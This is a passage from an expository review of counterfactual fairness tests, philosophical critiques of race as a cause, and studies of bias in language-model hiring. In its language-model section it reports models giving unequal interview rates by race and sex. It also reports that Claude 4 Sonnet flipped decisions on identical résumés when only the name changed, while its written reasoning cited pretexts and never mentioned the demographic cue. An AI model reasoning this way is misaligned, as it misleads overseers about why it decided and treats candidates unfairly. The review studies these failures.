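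With any one-to-one pairing, the net flipset (the size of the negative flipset minus the size of the positive one) equals the number of men hired minus the number of women hired. Large flipsets can cancel out, as the flips did in Themis's results. The distance measure determines which individuals are in the flipsets.

### What FlipTest found on four datasets

Exact matching is slow on large datasets and can't match a person who wasn't in the original sample. A person's match can also change a lot when the rest of the sample changes. Black and colleagues therefore trained a GAN to approximate the map. Its generator turns a woman's record into a man's, and training penalises both unrealistic records and large changes. They tested it on two groups with identical distributions. Both flipsets should have been empty, but each contained about 3% of the data.

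The table gives their main result for each dataset. "Worse off" counts members of the starting group who got a less favourable decision than their counterparts.

| Dataset | Mapping | Worse off | Better off | Largest differences in the flipsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago police risk list | Black to white | 1,290 | 4 | Narcotics arrests |
| Simulated hiring | Women to men | 715 | 1,215 | Experience, hair length |
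| Law school | Black to white | 835 | 0 | Admission test score |
| Simulated arrest records | High-arrest to low-arrest group | 2,572 | 0 | Number of arrests |

Black and colleagues knew the right answer for the Chicago test because they had deliberately built the model to rely on age and narcotics arrests. Narcotics arrests ranked first in the transparency report. The 1,290 people were about a third of the 3,683 Black people whom the model classed as high risk.

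The hiring model shows why flipsets can be more useful than a group comparison. It hired women and men at nearly equal rates, 30% and 27%, but it had learned to favour long hair as a way of hiring more women. The women who did worse than their counterparts tended to have shorter hair and more experience than the average woman. The flipset counts are inexact, however. With 10,000 people of each sex, those hiring rates imply a net flipset of 200 to 400 after allowing for rounding. The actual figure was 500, and the excess must come from the approximate map.

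Black and colleagues ran the same analysis on the law school data with counterparts from Kusner and colleagues' causal model. For a classifier that predicts whether a student will finish the first year in the top half, the negative flipset contained 811 people with the causal counterparts and 835 with the GAN's. The positive flipset was empty in both cases.

This near-agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. Similar totals don't mean that the methods picked the same people, and the GAN's flipset included Black applicants with higher grades and test scores. The classifier also gave weight to race itself, and both methods changed that input, so some of the agreement may come from that change rather than from how they adjusted grades and scores.

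### Comparing groups of neighbours

A single pair may be a fluke, especially if one of the two people is close to the model's dividing line. Situation testing, which takes its name from a legal tool for proving discrimination, compares groups instead. For each complainant, its data-mining version finds the k most similar people in her own group and the k most similar people in the other group. It then computes

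Δp = p_c − p_t,

where p_c is the share of refusals among people in her group and p_t the share in the other group. A positive Δp suggests discrimination.

Alvarez and Ruggieri proposed a counterfactual version in 2023 and extended it in 2025. It still compares the complainant with similar women, but the men are chosen for their similarity to her causal counterpart rather than to her. For the woman who earns $88,000, the men would earn about $103,000. This helps with realism because everyone in both groups is a real person, and the causal model is used only to decide which people to select.

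The method treats a difference as statistically significant if

Δp − 1.645 × √((p_c(1 − p_c) + p_t(1 − p_t)) / k)

is above zero. The table shows how many people each method flagged with k = 15. The figures in brackets count only the significant cases.

| Data and protected attribute | Situation testing | Counterfactual situation testing | Counterfactual fairness, single pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
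| Simulated loans, sex | 55 (44) | 288 (272) | 376 |
| Law school, race | 33 (28) | 256 (244) | 231 |
| Law school, sex | 77 (57) | 78 (43) | 56 |

The counterfactual version found far more cases in the first two rows because, in the causal models, sex strongly affects the simulated finances and race strongly affects grades and test scores. In the last row, where sex has little effect, the two versions flagged almost the same number of people, and plain situation testing found a larger number of significant cases.

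Imperfect matching near the cut-off can explain even the 55 cases flagged by plain situation testing. The simulated bank gives the same decision to any man and woman with the same salary and balance, so a perfect all-else-equal comparison would flag nobody. But the nearest men are never identical to the nearest women. In these 55 cases, the women's average salary and balance give a score of about 224,800, just below the cut-off, and the men's give about 227,900, just above it.

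Comparing groups can also reveal a pattern that comparing a single pair would miss. One woman in the loan data got the same decision as her causal counterpart, so the bank was counterfactually fair to her. But the bank refused 8 of 16 similar women, counting her, and none of 16 men, counting her counterpart. The lower confidence limit for the difference in refusal rates is 0.29, well above zero.

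The formula is less reliable when refusal rates are extreme. For another complainant, the bank refused all 16 women and none of the 16 men, and the formula gave a confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.00, even though a sample of 32 people leaves some uncertainty. Alvarez and Ruggieri note that exact methods exist for small samples.

They also tested what happens when two protected attributes change together. With k = 15, only 8 non-white women counted as victims of both race and sex discrimination when the method tested each attribute separately. When it treated "non-white woman" as one category and compared that group with everyone else, the number rose to 130. Most of the additional women showed a large gap by race but almost none by sex, so requiring a large gap on each attribute excluded them.

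### Where the methods fail

A causal model can be wrong in ways the data can't reveal, such as omitting a hidden common cause or having an arrow in the wrong direction. Kusner and colleagues add that even experiments on every variable generally can't confirm the equations needed for counterfactuals, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations.

The hiring example shows how this affects a verdict. In one causal model, each of the three women would have had two more years of experience as a man. In another, she would have had 12 years minus her actual experience. Both models produce men with exactly 4, 7 and 10 years. Under the first, only the woman with 5 years gets a different decision. Under the second, all three do, including the woman with 8 years, who would have had 4 as a man and would not have been hired. The second model is hard to believe because of what we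 know about careers, not because of anything in these six records.

Optimal transport doesn't avoid the problem. With one attribute and squared cost, it always preserves the order within the group, so it gives the same answer as the first model. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) identifies conditions under which such a map can stand in for an unknown causal model and argues that the main condition nearly always holds in fairness problems, but its stronger guarantees apply to an ideal setting. Maughan and colleagues also use a statistical substitute for a causal model, in a tool that monitors models in use. The tool multiplies each attribute's influence on the decision by its influence on a prediction of protected status, then adds up the results. They warn that it may produce false positives by treating correlations as causes.

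There is also more than one way to define a counterfactual. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) applied a different criterion to the law school data and found that this can affect which models to use. *Transporting the Past* (2026) applies optimal transport to "backtracking" counterfactuals, which keep the causal laws fixed and change the background conditions.

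**The choice of distance** can determine a FlipTest result. Suppose one woman has 5 years of experience and a test score of 60, and another has 7 years and 80. One man has 5 years and 80, and another has 7 years and 60. The model again hires anyone with at least 6 years. If scores run from 0 to 100, a 20-point difference outweighs a 2-year difference, so the map pairs people with equal scores, and both women get different decisions from their counterparts. If the same scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the 20-point difference becomes 0.2, so the map pairs people with equal experience and the flipset is empty.

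Putting every attribute on a common scale keeps attributes with large numeric ranges from dominating the matching, but it still assumes that one standard deviation of experience matters as much as one standard deviation of test score. Black and colleagues rescaled the Chicago and hiring data, but not the law school data. Admission test scores in the law school data run up to 48 and grades only up to 4, so test scores probably dominated the matching.

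One-to-one matching also forces some poor comparisons. Men in Adult are about four times as likely to be husbands as women are to be wives, so an exact map from men to women could match at most about a quarter of the husbands with wives. The other husbands would be matched with real women, which avoids the problem of the female husband, but those women would not be married and living with a spouse. Black and colleagues saw a similar effect in the Chicago data. When they matched only people with high official risk scores, some older Black people were apparently matched with younger white people, because nearly all the white people in that category were young.

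Sparse data affect the neighbour methods most. If few people resemble the complainant or her counterpart, the method has to include people who don't. The law school data contain about 1,830 non-white women, so a group of 250 neighbours includes roughly one in seven of them. As the number of neighbours (k) grows, Δp approaches the overall difference between the groups' refusal rates, and the individual test turns into a group test. For race, raising k from 15 to 250 increased the number of flagged applicants from 256 to 503. Alvarez and Ruggieri allow for a maximum distance to neighbours, which would keep the comparisons closer but leave some complainants with too few neighbours for a test.

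### When a difference may be legitimate

Changing more attributes exposes proxy bias, but it also treats every difference between the groups as potential discrimination. Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection*, face the same difficulty with a method that works in reverse. It starts with a refused applicant and makes small changes to her record until the model approves it. A second classifier, trained to predict sex from the same attributes, then predicts the applicant's sex from the edited record.

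In an example from Cornacchia and colleagues, a bank refuses a loan to a researcher called Anna. Their method changes the length of her employment contract, her monthly income and her regular transactions, and the bank approves the new profile. A second classifier, which predicts gender from the profile, labels the original a woman's and the new one a man's. Cornacchia and colleagues take this as a sign of bias, and they compare how often it happens to women and to men. But income and job security help a lender predict repayment. If men have more of both, a bank that used only these two factors could produce the same result.

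FlipTest has the same limitation. In the simulated arrest data, the model used only the number of arrests, and all 2,572 people in the flipset had more arrests than their counterparts. FairTest, an earlier tool, compared people with similar numbers of arrests and found no subgroup with a stronger association than the population as a whole. Black and colleagues say FairTest's comparison makes sense if arrests strongly indicate risk but is harder to defend if arrests are irrelevant.

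Some effects of a protected attribute are relevant to a model's predictions. *SPARC* (2024) gives the example of diseases that occur mostly in one sex. A diagnostic model would be worse for both sexes if sex could not influence its predictions, directly or indirectly.

### Changing the attribute along some paths only

The standard example for separating such effects is a dispute over admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) recounts that the university rejected women more often than men because more women applied to competitive departments. In a hypothetical version, one department admits 60% of applicants of either sex and another admits 20%. If 80 of 100 men apply to the easier department and 80 of 100 women apply to the harder one, the university admits 52 men and 28 women, although neither department treats the sexes differently.

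Chiappa (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed changing the protected attribute only along the causal paths that the tester considers unfair. A path is a chain of effects, such as sex influencing the choice of department, which influences admission. If the tester considers that path fair, a female applicant's male counterpart applies to the same department as she did. The test measures only the remaining effects of sex, such as a department marking women down.

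*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) explains how to compute this. The method works through the attributes from causes to effects. It passes on the changed value along the chosen paths and the original value along all others. Applied to the woman with a salary of $88,000, this gives three possible counterparts:

| Effects of sex that the tester removes | Salary | Balance | Score | Decision |
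|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, as in a flip-only test | $88,000 | $25,400 | 215,000 | Refused |
| Only the direct effect on balance | $88,000 | $26,600 | 221,000 | Refused |
| All effects | $103,000 | $31,100 | 258,500 | Approved |

The bank discriminates against her under this test only if the tester counts the salary gap as unfair. As the same table shows, the path-specific test is the same as counterfactual fairness if every path is unfair, and the same as a flip-only test if only the direct path from sex to the decision is unfair.

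A path-specific counterpart combines entries from two versions of a person, so it can again be unrealistic. The combination is realistic for a woman whose male counterpart applies to the same department. But if a tester working with the Adult dataset decides that effects through marriage are fair, and so holds the relationship entry fixed, a husband's counterpart is again a woman recorded as a husband.

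The larger disagreement is over which causal paths are fair, and a causal model can't settle that. Kusner and colleagues accept the effect of sex on the choice of course because they regard the choice as under the applicant's control. Alvarez and Ruggieri use the salary penalty in their simulation to represent women discouraged from entering well-paid, male-dominated work, and they count its effects as potential discrimination. But discouragement could also influence the choice of course. A bank may also have a legal justification for using salary, even if salary reflects past unfairness. A tester can at least name the disputed paths and report the results of treating each as fair and then as unfair.

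## Is there a fact about who the counterpart would have been?

Causal models and matching can fill in the rest of a counterpart's record, but neither shows that there is one correct way to do it. Jessica Hullman (2023), in *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML*, quotes an example from the philosopher Lily Hu. Jamal is a Black student at a predominantly Black high school, with a grade average of 3.7. He applies for a job and the employer doesn't call him back. To find out whether that was fair, we need his white counterpart, "Greg". Hu offers three candidates:

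- a white student at the same school with a 3.7;
- a white student at the same school with a 3.9, which allows for the average gap between Black and white students there;
- a white student at a predominantly white school nearby with a 3.82, which allows for the national gap.

If the employer calls back everyone with at least 3.8, the second and third Gregs get callbacks, but Jamal and the first Greg don't. With more data, we might learn the size of each gap, but not which Greg is the right counterpart. Some critics conclude that, at least for race, there is no fact about which one is right.

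### Kohler-Hausmann's argument

The best-known version of this criticism comes from the legal scholar and sociologist Issa Kohler-Hausmann. Many social scientists and courts treat racial discrimination as the effect of a "treatment", much like the effect of a drug. The effect of a treatment on a person u is

Y_t(u) − Y_c(u),

where Y_t(u) is the outcome with the treatment and Y_c(u) is the outcome without it. Both terms refer to the same person, so the treatment must change one thing and leave the rest of the person alone. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that race cannot fit this model:

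1. Race is a social status. Social relations and meanings with a long history, including slavery, immigration law and segregation, make a person Black or white in the United States. Skin colour only marks the status.
2. A person's race shapes their schooling, neighbourhood and medical care, and how other people interpret what they do.
3. So no treatment can change a person's race and leave the rest of the person the same. A treatment that changes only one thing can change only a sign of race, such as skin colour.
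4. "Discrimination" both describes an act and condemns it, and people can apply the word only if they know what the social categories mean.
5. So no causal effect is enough to identify discrimination. That also takes an account of what the category is and a moral view of how its members should be treated.

Kohler-Hausmann illustrates the third step by asking how many people would have used the Washington Metro on 20 January 2017 if Hillary Clinton had been inaugurated instead of Donald Trump. We can't swap the two politicians and keep everything else the same, because Clinton could have been inaugurated only if the election had gone differently. Similarly, a Black man's white counterpart would have had a different life up to that point.

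The fourth step uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's idea of *thick* ethical concepts, such as "coward" and "brutality". "Bad" only evaluates an act, whereas "cowardly" also describes it.

The title refers to a 1984 *Saturday Night Live* sketch in which Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and explores New York as a white man. A shop gives him a free newspaper. Passengers on a bus start a party after the last Black man gets off. A bank lends him $50,000 although he has no collateral, credit or identification.

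Kohler-Hausmann treats the shop as a perfect experiment, assuming that Murphy's clothes, speech and manner are the same each time. Murphy pays for the newspaper when he appears Black and gets it free when he appears white. She accepts this counterfactual as true, but denies that it is what makes the shopkeeper's behaviour discriminatory. A shopkeeper who charged only people with freckles would produce an equally clear causal effect, but we would call him odd or mean rather than discriminatory. Race differs from freckles in its history and social meaning, which the experiment doesn't measure.

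She also cites the lawsuit over admissions at Harvard. The plaintiffs' expert estimated that a certain kind of Asian American applicant with a 25% chance of admission would have had more than a 36% chance if treated as white, and more than a 95% chance if treated as African American. Someone could accept those estimates and still disagree with the plaintiffs that the policy was wrong.

Steps 1 to 3 of the argument concern whether race can be a cause in the required sense. Steps 4 and 5 would hold even if race could be such a cause. The freckles example shows this, since freckles are easy to change without changing anything else. Most of the replies address steps 1 to 3.

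Kohler-Hausmann thinks experiments on discrimination are often convincing because most people already agree that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same response, whatever their race. But she rejects one common way of separating disparate treatment from disparate impact, in which race alone causes the first and something merely correlated with race causes the second. If segregated housing is part of what race is, an address is not just a neutral fact correlated with race.

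### Changing what the decision-maker perceives

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, make the decision-maker the subject of the experiment and the race that the decision-maker perceives the treatment, which avoids changing anyone's race. A prosecutor, for example, might read one of two case files that differ only in the suspect's stated race.

This also settles when the treatment happens. In *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner suggests that it happens when the decision-maker first perceives the characteristic. Researchers can then hold constant whatever was fixed by then, such as the suspect's education, but should be careful with anything that came later.

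Kohler-Hausmann describes a North Carolina case that shows why the timing matters. An expert for the Department of Justice compared the outcomes of traffic stops for Latino and other drivers. The judge objected that the expert had not adjusted for factors such as how drivers behaved towards the officer. On Greiner and Rubin's view, this adjustment could hide discrimination, because an officer who is hostile from the start may provoke the behaviour.

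The approach works best for a single decision by someone who knew nothing about the person beforehand. It sets aside all earlier disadvantage. It also doesn't fit every decision. Kohler-Hausmann points out that police commanders deciding where to send officers always know the racial make-up of each neighbourhood, so there is no moment when they first perceive it.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) give a more basic answer in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*. They argue that perceiving someone's race also changes how the decision-maker perceives everything else. They imagine a society that believes in witches and recognises them by their warts and pointed hats. An anthropologist shows people a woman who waves a stick and moves her lips. When she has the hat and warts, they see a witch casting a spell with a wand. When she doesn't, they see a woman waving a branch and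 talking to herself. The movements are identical, but the viewers perceive two different acts rather than the same act done by a witch or by an ordinary woman.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann consider two people, one Black and one white, arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. A prosecutor may find the Black person's presence there expected and the white person's surprising. Two case files with the same location may therefore differ in how expected the person's presence there seems, so the researcher has to decide which similarity matters.

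Much can depend on that decision. Suppose police make one arrest for every two offences by people in a heavily policed group, and one for every four offences by anyone else. Two suspects, one from the heavily policed group and one from outside it, each have two earlier arrests, which suggests four past offences for the first and eight for the second. A prosecutor who charges anyone with at least two earlier arrests would charge both, while one who charges anyone with at least six estimated offences would charge only the second.

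If we change only the group and keep the number of arrests, the first prosecutor passes and the second fails. If we compare people with the same past conduct, the second prosecutor passes, while the first charges people in the heavily policed group after half as much offending. The two comparisons rest on the same causal facts but on different views of whether people with equal arrest records or people with equal conduct should be treated equally.

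In a 2022 study, Gaebler and colleagues found that prosecutors charged Black and white people at similar rates when their files were alike. They took this as evidence that race had little effect on charging decisions. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that this finding shows an absence of discrimination only if prosecutors ought to treat those files alike.

This is a good objection to the conclusion, but it doesn't undermine the experiment. A prosecutor can still read two files that differ in one line, and the difference in charging rates is still a well-defined effect of that line. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say themselves that testing for discrimination is neither impossible nor misguided. They want researchers to state and defend the social and moral assumptions behind their tests.

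### Splitting race into parts, or changing its signals

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, accept that race is socially constructed but draw the opposite conclusion to Kohler-Hausmann's. If race consists of many elements, such as dialect and neighbourhood, researchers can study the elements they can change without having to imagine a person whose whole race has changed.

Kohler-Hausmann objects that the effect of each element may depend on the others, and she compares race to carbon, which forms diamond or graphite depending on how the atoms are arranged. A simple case supports her. Suppose a landlord refuses applicants only if both their dialect and their current neighbourhood suggest that they are Black. For an applicant with neither sign, changing either one alone has no effect, so the separate effects add up to zero, but changing both leads to a refusal. Researchers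 can deal with this by testing combinations, though they still need a reason for including some elements in the bundle and not others.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, thinks that researchers usually change signals of race, not parts of race itself. He compares race to the authenticity of a painting. Society decides that originals are worth more than near-perfect copies, so the value of authenticity is a social construct. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to see whether the price rises, but a researcher can label an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The label matters because buyers normally rely on it to judge whether a painting is authentic.

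In the same way, a researcher changes a signal of race to the value it would normally have if the person's race were different. Sometimes blocking the signal is enough. Weinberger cites a study that compared the races of drivers stopped by police in daylight and after dark, when officers can't easily see who is driving. A larger racial disparity by day suggests that officers use race when they can see it.

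Weinberger's view differs from Greiner and Rubin's when the decision-maker is wrong about a person's race. If an employer rejects a white applicant because he believes the applicant is Black, perceived race has caused the rejection. Weinberger's account can exclude this case, because it concerns signals that reliably track a person's actual social status. He admits this may be controversial.

He also describes where his method stops working. After the first presidential debate of 2016, academics restaged it with a man as Hillary Clinton and a woman as Donald Trump, using the same words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the original and wondered why he smiled so much. Their reaction does not show that Clinton escaped sexism, because people may judge a smiling man differently from a smiling woman, so perhaps the actor should have smiled less. The same could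 be said of almost every gesture. Weinberger concedes that once the list of things to change has no clear end, there is no longer a precise causal question to answer.

He thinks the law still needs causal tests where they are useful. An employer may legally reject someone out of personal dislike. If we could never separate changing a person's race from changing everything about them, we couldn't tell that kind of rejection from a racial one. Kohler-Hausmann has a similar worry about the opposite approach, which treats race as only skin colour. On that view, disliking someone's race is no different from disliking their freckles. These positions are easier to combine than either side suggests. A causal test can show whether a signal of race changed the decision, and the social history of race explains why that matters more than a decision changed by freckles.

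### When a change in race is well defined

In the most technical reply, *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) try to state exactly when it makes sense to speak of changing race alone. They begin with *modularity*, the requirement that each variable in a causal model can be changed without directly changing the others. If a person's name and education are part of what race is, a model that lists race as a separate variable beside them breaks this requirement.

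Their solution uses two models, one detailed and one coarse. They explain it with a bird trained to peck at anything red. The detailed model has the shades crimson, scarlet, cyan and turquoise, and the coarse model has only the colours red and blue. Changing an object from red to blue always changes its shade too, but this causes no problem because colour and shade are never in the same model. A rule, τ, links the two models by mapping crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue.

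The coarse model is accurate only if the choice of shade makes no difference to the bird. Write a and a′ for two detailed descriptions. Then

if τ(a) = τ(a′), then P(Y | do(a)) = P(Y | do(a′)),

where Y is the outcome and "do" means setting the description by intervention. This follows from the condition that Mossé and colleagues call *causal consistency*. If the bird pecked at crimson but not at scarlet, "the effect of red" would have no single value.

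For race, the detailed description might include appearance, ancestry, name, school and neighbourhood. A change of race then has a well-defined effect if every detailed way of making that change has the same effect on the decision.

With a cut-off of 3.8, the three Gregs get different decisions, so "what would have happened if Jamal were white?" has no single answer until someone chooses between them. With a cut-off of 3.5 all three get a call, and with a cut-off of 4.0 none of them does, so we don't need to know which Greg is the real counterpart. A tester can therefore try every counterpart that can reasonably be defended and check whether the decisions differ.

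Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that exact consistency is a very strict requirement. For example, changing a university from Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university, may affect an employer differently from changing a name. The paper allows approximate consistency, but deciding how close is close enough is partly a moral question. It also leaves open whether any plausible definition of race would pass in many settings. Tolbert (2024), in *Causal Agnosticism about Race*, argues that race often violates the conditions for inferring that something is a cause, and recommends withholding judgement.

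A test that changes one detail may compare a large, typical group with a small, unusual one, or with a group that has no members. In the 2025 paper, Mossé and colleagues reject comparisons involving empty groups but defend some involving unusual ones. Black students at mostly white schools may be rare, for example, yet a tester can reasonably hold that they deserve the same opportunities as their white classmates. By this standard, a female "Husband" in the Adult dataset is a poor counterpart because almost nobody fits that description, while a very young graduate can be a good one.

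They also offer a causal reading of Kohler-Hausmann's own view. We can ask whether Murphy would have paid for the newspaper if he had been white, or whether he would have paid if being Black had a different social meaning. Both questions are causal, but the make-up helps answer only the first.

### A column can change alone

Much of the dispute disappears when the decision-maker is a model with a column for race, because a tester can change that entry alone, however closely race and schooling are connected in society. Greiner and Rubin's approach also fits such a model better than a prosecutor, because the tester controls everything the model receives.

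How a model uses other entries can still depend on race. For instance, it might learn to give an arrest more weight in a Black person's record. The effect of the flip then varies between records, but it has an exact value for each one. The flip-only test therefore has a clear causal meaning, even when the record is implausible.

What it measures is the effect of the column. The effect of a social status would be

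f(x*, white) − f(x, Black),

where f is the model's output, x is the rest of the person's actual record and x* is the rest of the white counterpart's record. As in the earlier case of the cleaner, this difference is the flip-only result plus the effect of changing x to x*. A tester can compute the flip-only result without any theory of race, so the whole disagreement about Jamal's counterpart is a disagreement about x*.

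Suppose a model gives each student 10 points per grade point, plus 1 point if the race column contains "white". Jamal's score is 37.

| White counterpart | Grade average | Score | Lead over Jamal | Lead if the model has no race column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same school, same grades | 3.7 | 38.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Same school, adjusted grades | 3.9 | 40.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Mostly white school, adjusted grades | 3.82 | 39.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

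Everyone can agree that the column is worth one point and that deleting it removes exactly that point. But deleting it doesn't settle whether a white Jamal would have led by one point, 2.2 or three, because that depends on the choice of counterpart.

The entry in the column also differs from the status itself, because it records how someone classified the person, and that classification can depend on other facts about them. Kohler-Hausmann cites research finding that observers in the United States tend to reclassify successful people as white and unsuccessful people as Black. In data that relies on observers, the race column may therefore partly reflect success.

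The moral part of Kohler-Hausmann's argument applies to a model as much as to a shopkeeper. A model could also give one point for freckles, and flipping that column would change the score by the same amount. A tester who calls the one-point difference for race discriminatory has to argue that students with equal grades should get equal scores. Someone who thinks Jamal's 3.7 was harder to earn than the first Greg's might reply that equal scores would also be unfair to Jamal.

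## Do language models show different bias when the test looks like real use?

A language model's input is usually a single text, such as a résumé with instructions, with no column for race or sex. The model has to infer these from a *cue*, most often a name. Changing "Todd" to "Tamika" on a résumé rarely creates a contradiction like the female husband in the Adult dataset, because either person could have held the jobs listed.

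A test can describe a plausible person and still put the model in an artificial situation. An employer who screens applicants with a language model would probably tell it about the company, the vacancy and how few people can be interviewed. Many bias tests leave all of this out. For text, it therefore matters less whether the person could exist than whether anyone would use the model this way, and whether its bias changes when the test resembles real use.

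### Adding an employer to the test

Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran the most direct experiment on this question in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. Earlier studies had found that telling a model not to discriminate removed most bias by race and sex. Karvonen and Marks tested whether such instructions still worked when the prompt included details of a real employer.

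They used up to 120 real résumés from IT workers and gave each one names and pronouns suggesting a Black or white man or woman. The model had to decide whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt also contained one of four anti-bias instructions:

- a short reminder that discrimination is illegal;
- a warning about legal consequences, which also ruled out favouring historically disadvantaged groups;
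- advice to check for hidden assumptions, such as unnecessary requirements that might exclude protected groups;
- a long statement of fair hiring principles.

The simple setting gave no details of the company. The realistic setting included the employer's name (such as Meta), the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. Some versions also added an instruction for the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

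The table averages the published results over the four instructions. The gap is the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for white candidates, in percentage points.

| Model | Gap, simple | Gap, with Meta's details | Interviewed, simple | Interviewed, with Meta's details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 75% | 59% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 8.9 | 84% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 80% | 49% |
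| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 87% | 40% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 86% | 53% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 93% | 83% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 95% | 80% |

Racial bias was minimal in the simple setting but reached almost 12 points in the realistic one. It favoured Black candidates in all seven models. The gaps by sex were mostly smaller and favoured women, by up to 6.8 points for Mistral. GPT-4o already favoured women by 3.8 points in the simple setting, so not every model appeared unbiased there.

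No instruction worked best for every model. With Meta's details, Mistral's racial gap was 4 points under the legal warning and 15 under the advice about hidden assumptions, while Gemini's was 11 under the warning and 5 under the advice.

Asking the commercial models to write a sentence or two of reasoning before deciding reduced the racial gap to 0.2 points for Gemini, 2.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.8 for GPT-4o. Adding the top-10% rule raised the gaps to 7.2, 7.7 and 4.6 points, respectively. Karvonen and Marks used Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the newer Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under the rule.

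The written reasoning did not reveal the bias. In a separate test with a milder selection rule, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic cue changed, without mentioning race or sex in its reasoning. It accepted one résumé under the name Tamika Williams, citing 20 years of increasingly responsible IT experience, but rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, partly for its "outdated resume format".

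Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias by editing the open models' *activations*, the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. They averaged the activations for texts about each group and used the difference between the averages to find a direction, u, associated with race. During screening, they moved every activation v to a neutral midpoint b along that direction:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

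They did the same for sex. With Meta's details, the edit cut Gemma-3 12B's racial gap from 10.3 points to 0.2. Mistral's gap went from 11.6 points in favour of Black candidates to 0.6 in favour of white candidates. The directions came from a separate set of synthetic texts, so these results are good evidence that the original gaps depended on information about race rather than on quirks of a few names. However, as a side effect, the edit raised the share of candidates Gemma-3 12B selected for interview from 53% to 67%.

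### Is realism the cause, or the company's text?

Meta's careers page mentions people from all backgrounds and the value of "many different voices". A model might treat this language as a request to favour underrepresented candidates. Karvonen and Marks therefore deleted the final part of the text, which contained it, and retested the three commercial models. The gaps in favour of Black and female candidates remained similar in size.

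The bias again favoured Black and female candidates when the job was at Palantir in Texas. This is a weaker check on the effect of diversity language, because Palantir's text also includes a request for people with a wide range of backgrounds. The shortened Meta text is a better control, although it still includes phrases such as "Serve everyone". The bias seems to occur without explicit diversity language, but every company text contained some related ideas.

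The size of the gap depends on the company text used, so neither model has a single "realistic" level of bias. With General Motors's culture text and the top-10% rule, Mistral's racial gap was 5.7 points, half the gap with Meta's details alone. Gemma-2's gap was larger with General Motors, at 5.3 points compared with 2.1.

The lower interview rates are another possible explanation. As with flips on tabular records, a small preference changes a decision only when the candidate is near the cut-off, and few candidates are near it when a model interviews 95% of them.

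A rough calculation suggests that this explains only part of the change. Suppose Mistral's scores follow a bell curve and it adds the same small bonus to Black candidates' scores in both settings. Reducing the interview rate from 87% to 40% puts about 1.8 times as many candidates near the cut-off. The gap would then rise from 1.9 points to about 3.5, well short of the observed 11.6.

A better experiment would also add a text of the same length with no social content, and adjust the cut-off so that the model selects the same share of people for interviews in each setting. It would include prompts without anti-bias instructions too. Every result in the table comes from a prompt with such instructions, so the table can't show how much they helped in either setting.

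The "realistic" prompts are also only somewhat realistic. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that the prompts usually lacked a detailed job description. The top-10% rule made the models much more selective but did not reliably keep their interview rates to 10%, since they saw one candidate at a time and had no quota. When the models also wrote out their reasoning, the rule cut Gemini's interview rate from 87% to 47% and GPT-4o's from 80% to 20%. The experiment strongly supports the claim that a finding of no bias in one setting may not hold in another, but it gives only weak evidence of how large the bias would be at Meta.

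### Do artificial tests identify the least biased model?

A developer might use an artificial test to choose between models, even if it doesn't measure the amount of bias in real use. This works only if the models that do best on the test also do best in practice. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) checked this in seven models for stereotypes about gender and occupation.

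The researchers adapted three artificial tests from earlier studies. In one, the model reads a sentence such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and has to identify who "he" is. It then does the same with "she" in place of "he". A model that relies on stereotypes will be less likely to identify the physician when the pronoun is female. Another test compares the probabilities the model gives to male and female words after the sentence opening "accountant is".

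Lum and colleagues compared these tests with three writing tasks that people might actually give a model:

- a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a particular job;
- a short profile of an imaginary product user with that job;
- a paragraph about someone with that job for a person learning English.

The study found no correspondence between the two kinds of test. The least biased model on the artificial tests was also the least biased on the writing tasks only as often as expected by chance, which is one time in seven with seven models.

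Results on the writing tasks were also largely uncorrelated with one another, so a model that avoids stereotypes in bedtime stories may still use them in user profiles. A realistic test may therefore also need to match the particular use, because a different realistic task may predict bias in that use no better than an artificial one.

With only seven models, a correlation must be about 0.75 or higher to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the study cannot rule out a moderate relationship. It also measured stereotypes in writing rather than unequal decisions about people, so it does not show that artificial résumé tests rank models badly.

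### Newer audits with more realistic material

Both studies used models that developers have since replaced, and no one seems to have directly replicated Karvonen and Marks's comparison on newer ones. Audits from 2026 provide some indirect evidence.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on 6,006 real American job postings. For each posting, they created four pairs of fictitious candidates, 24,024 pairs in total. The candidates in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. They modelled the test on a field experiment in which 108 large American firms had favoured applicants with white names by 1.6 percentage points overall.

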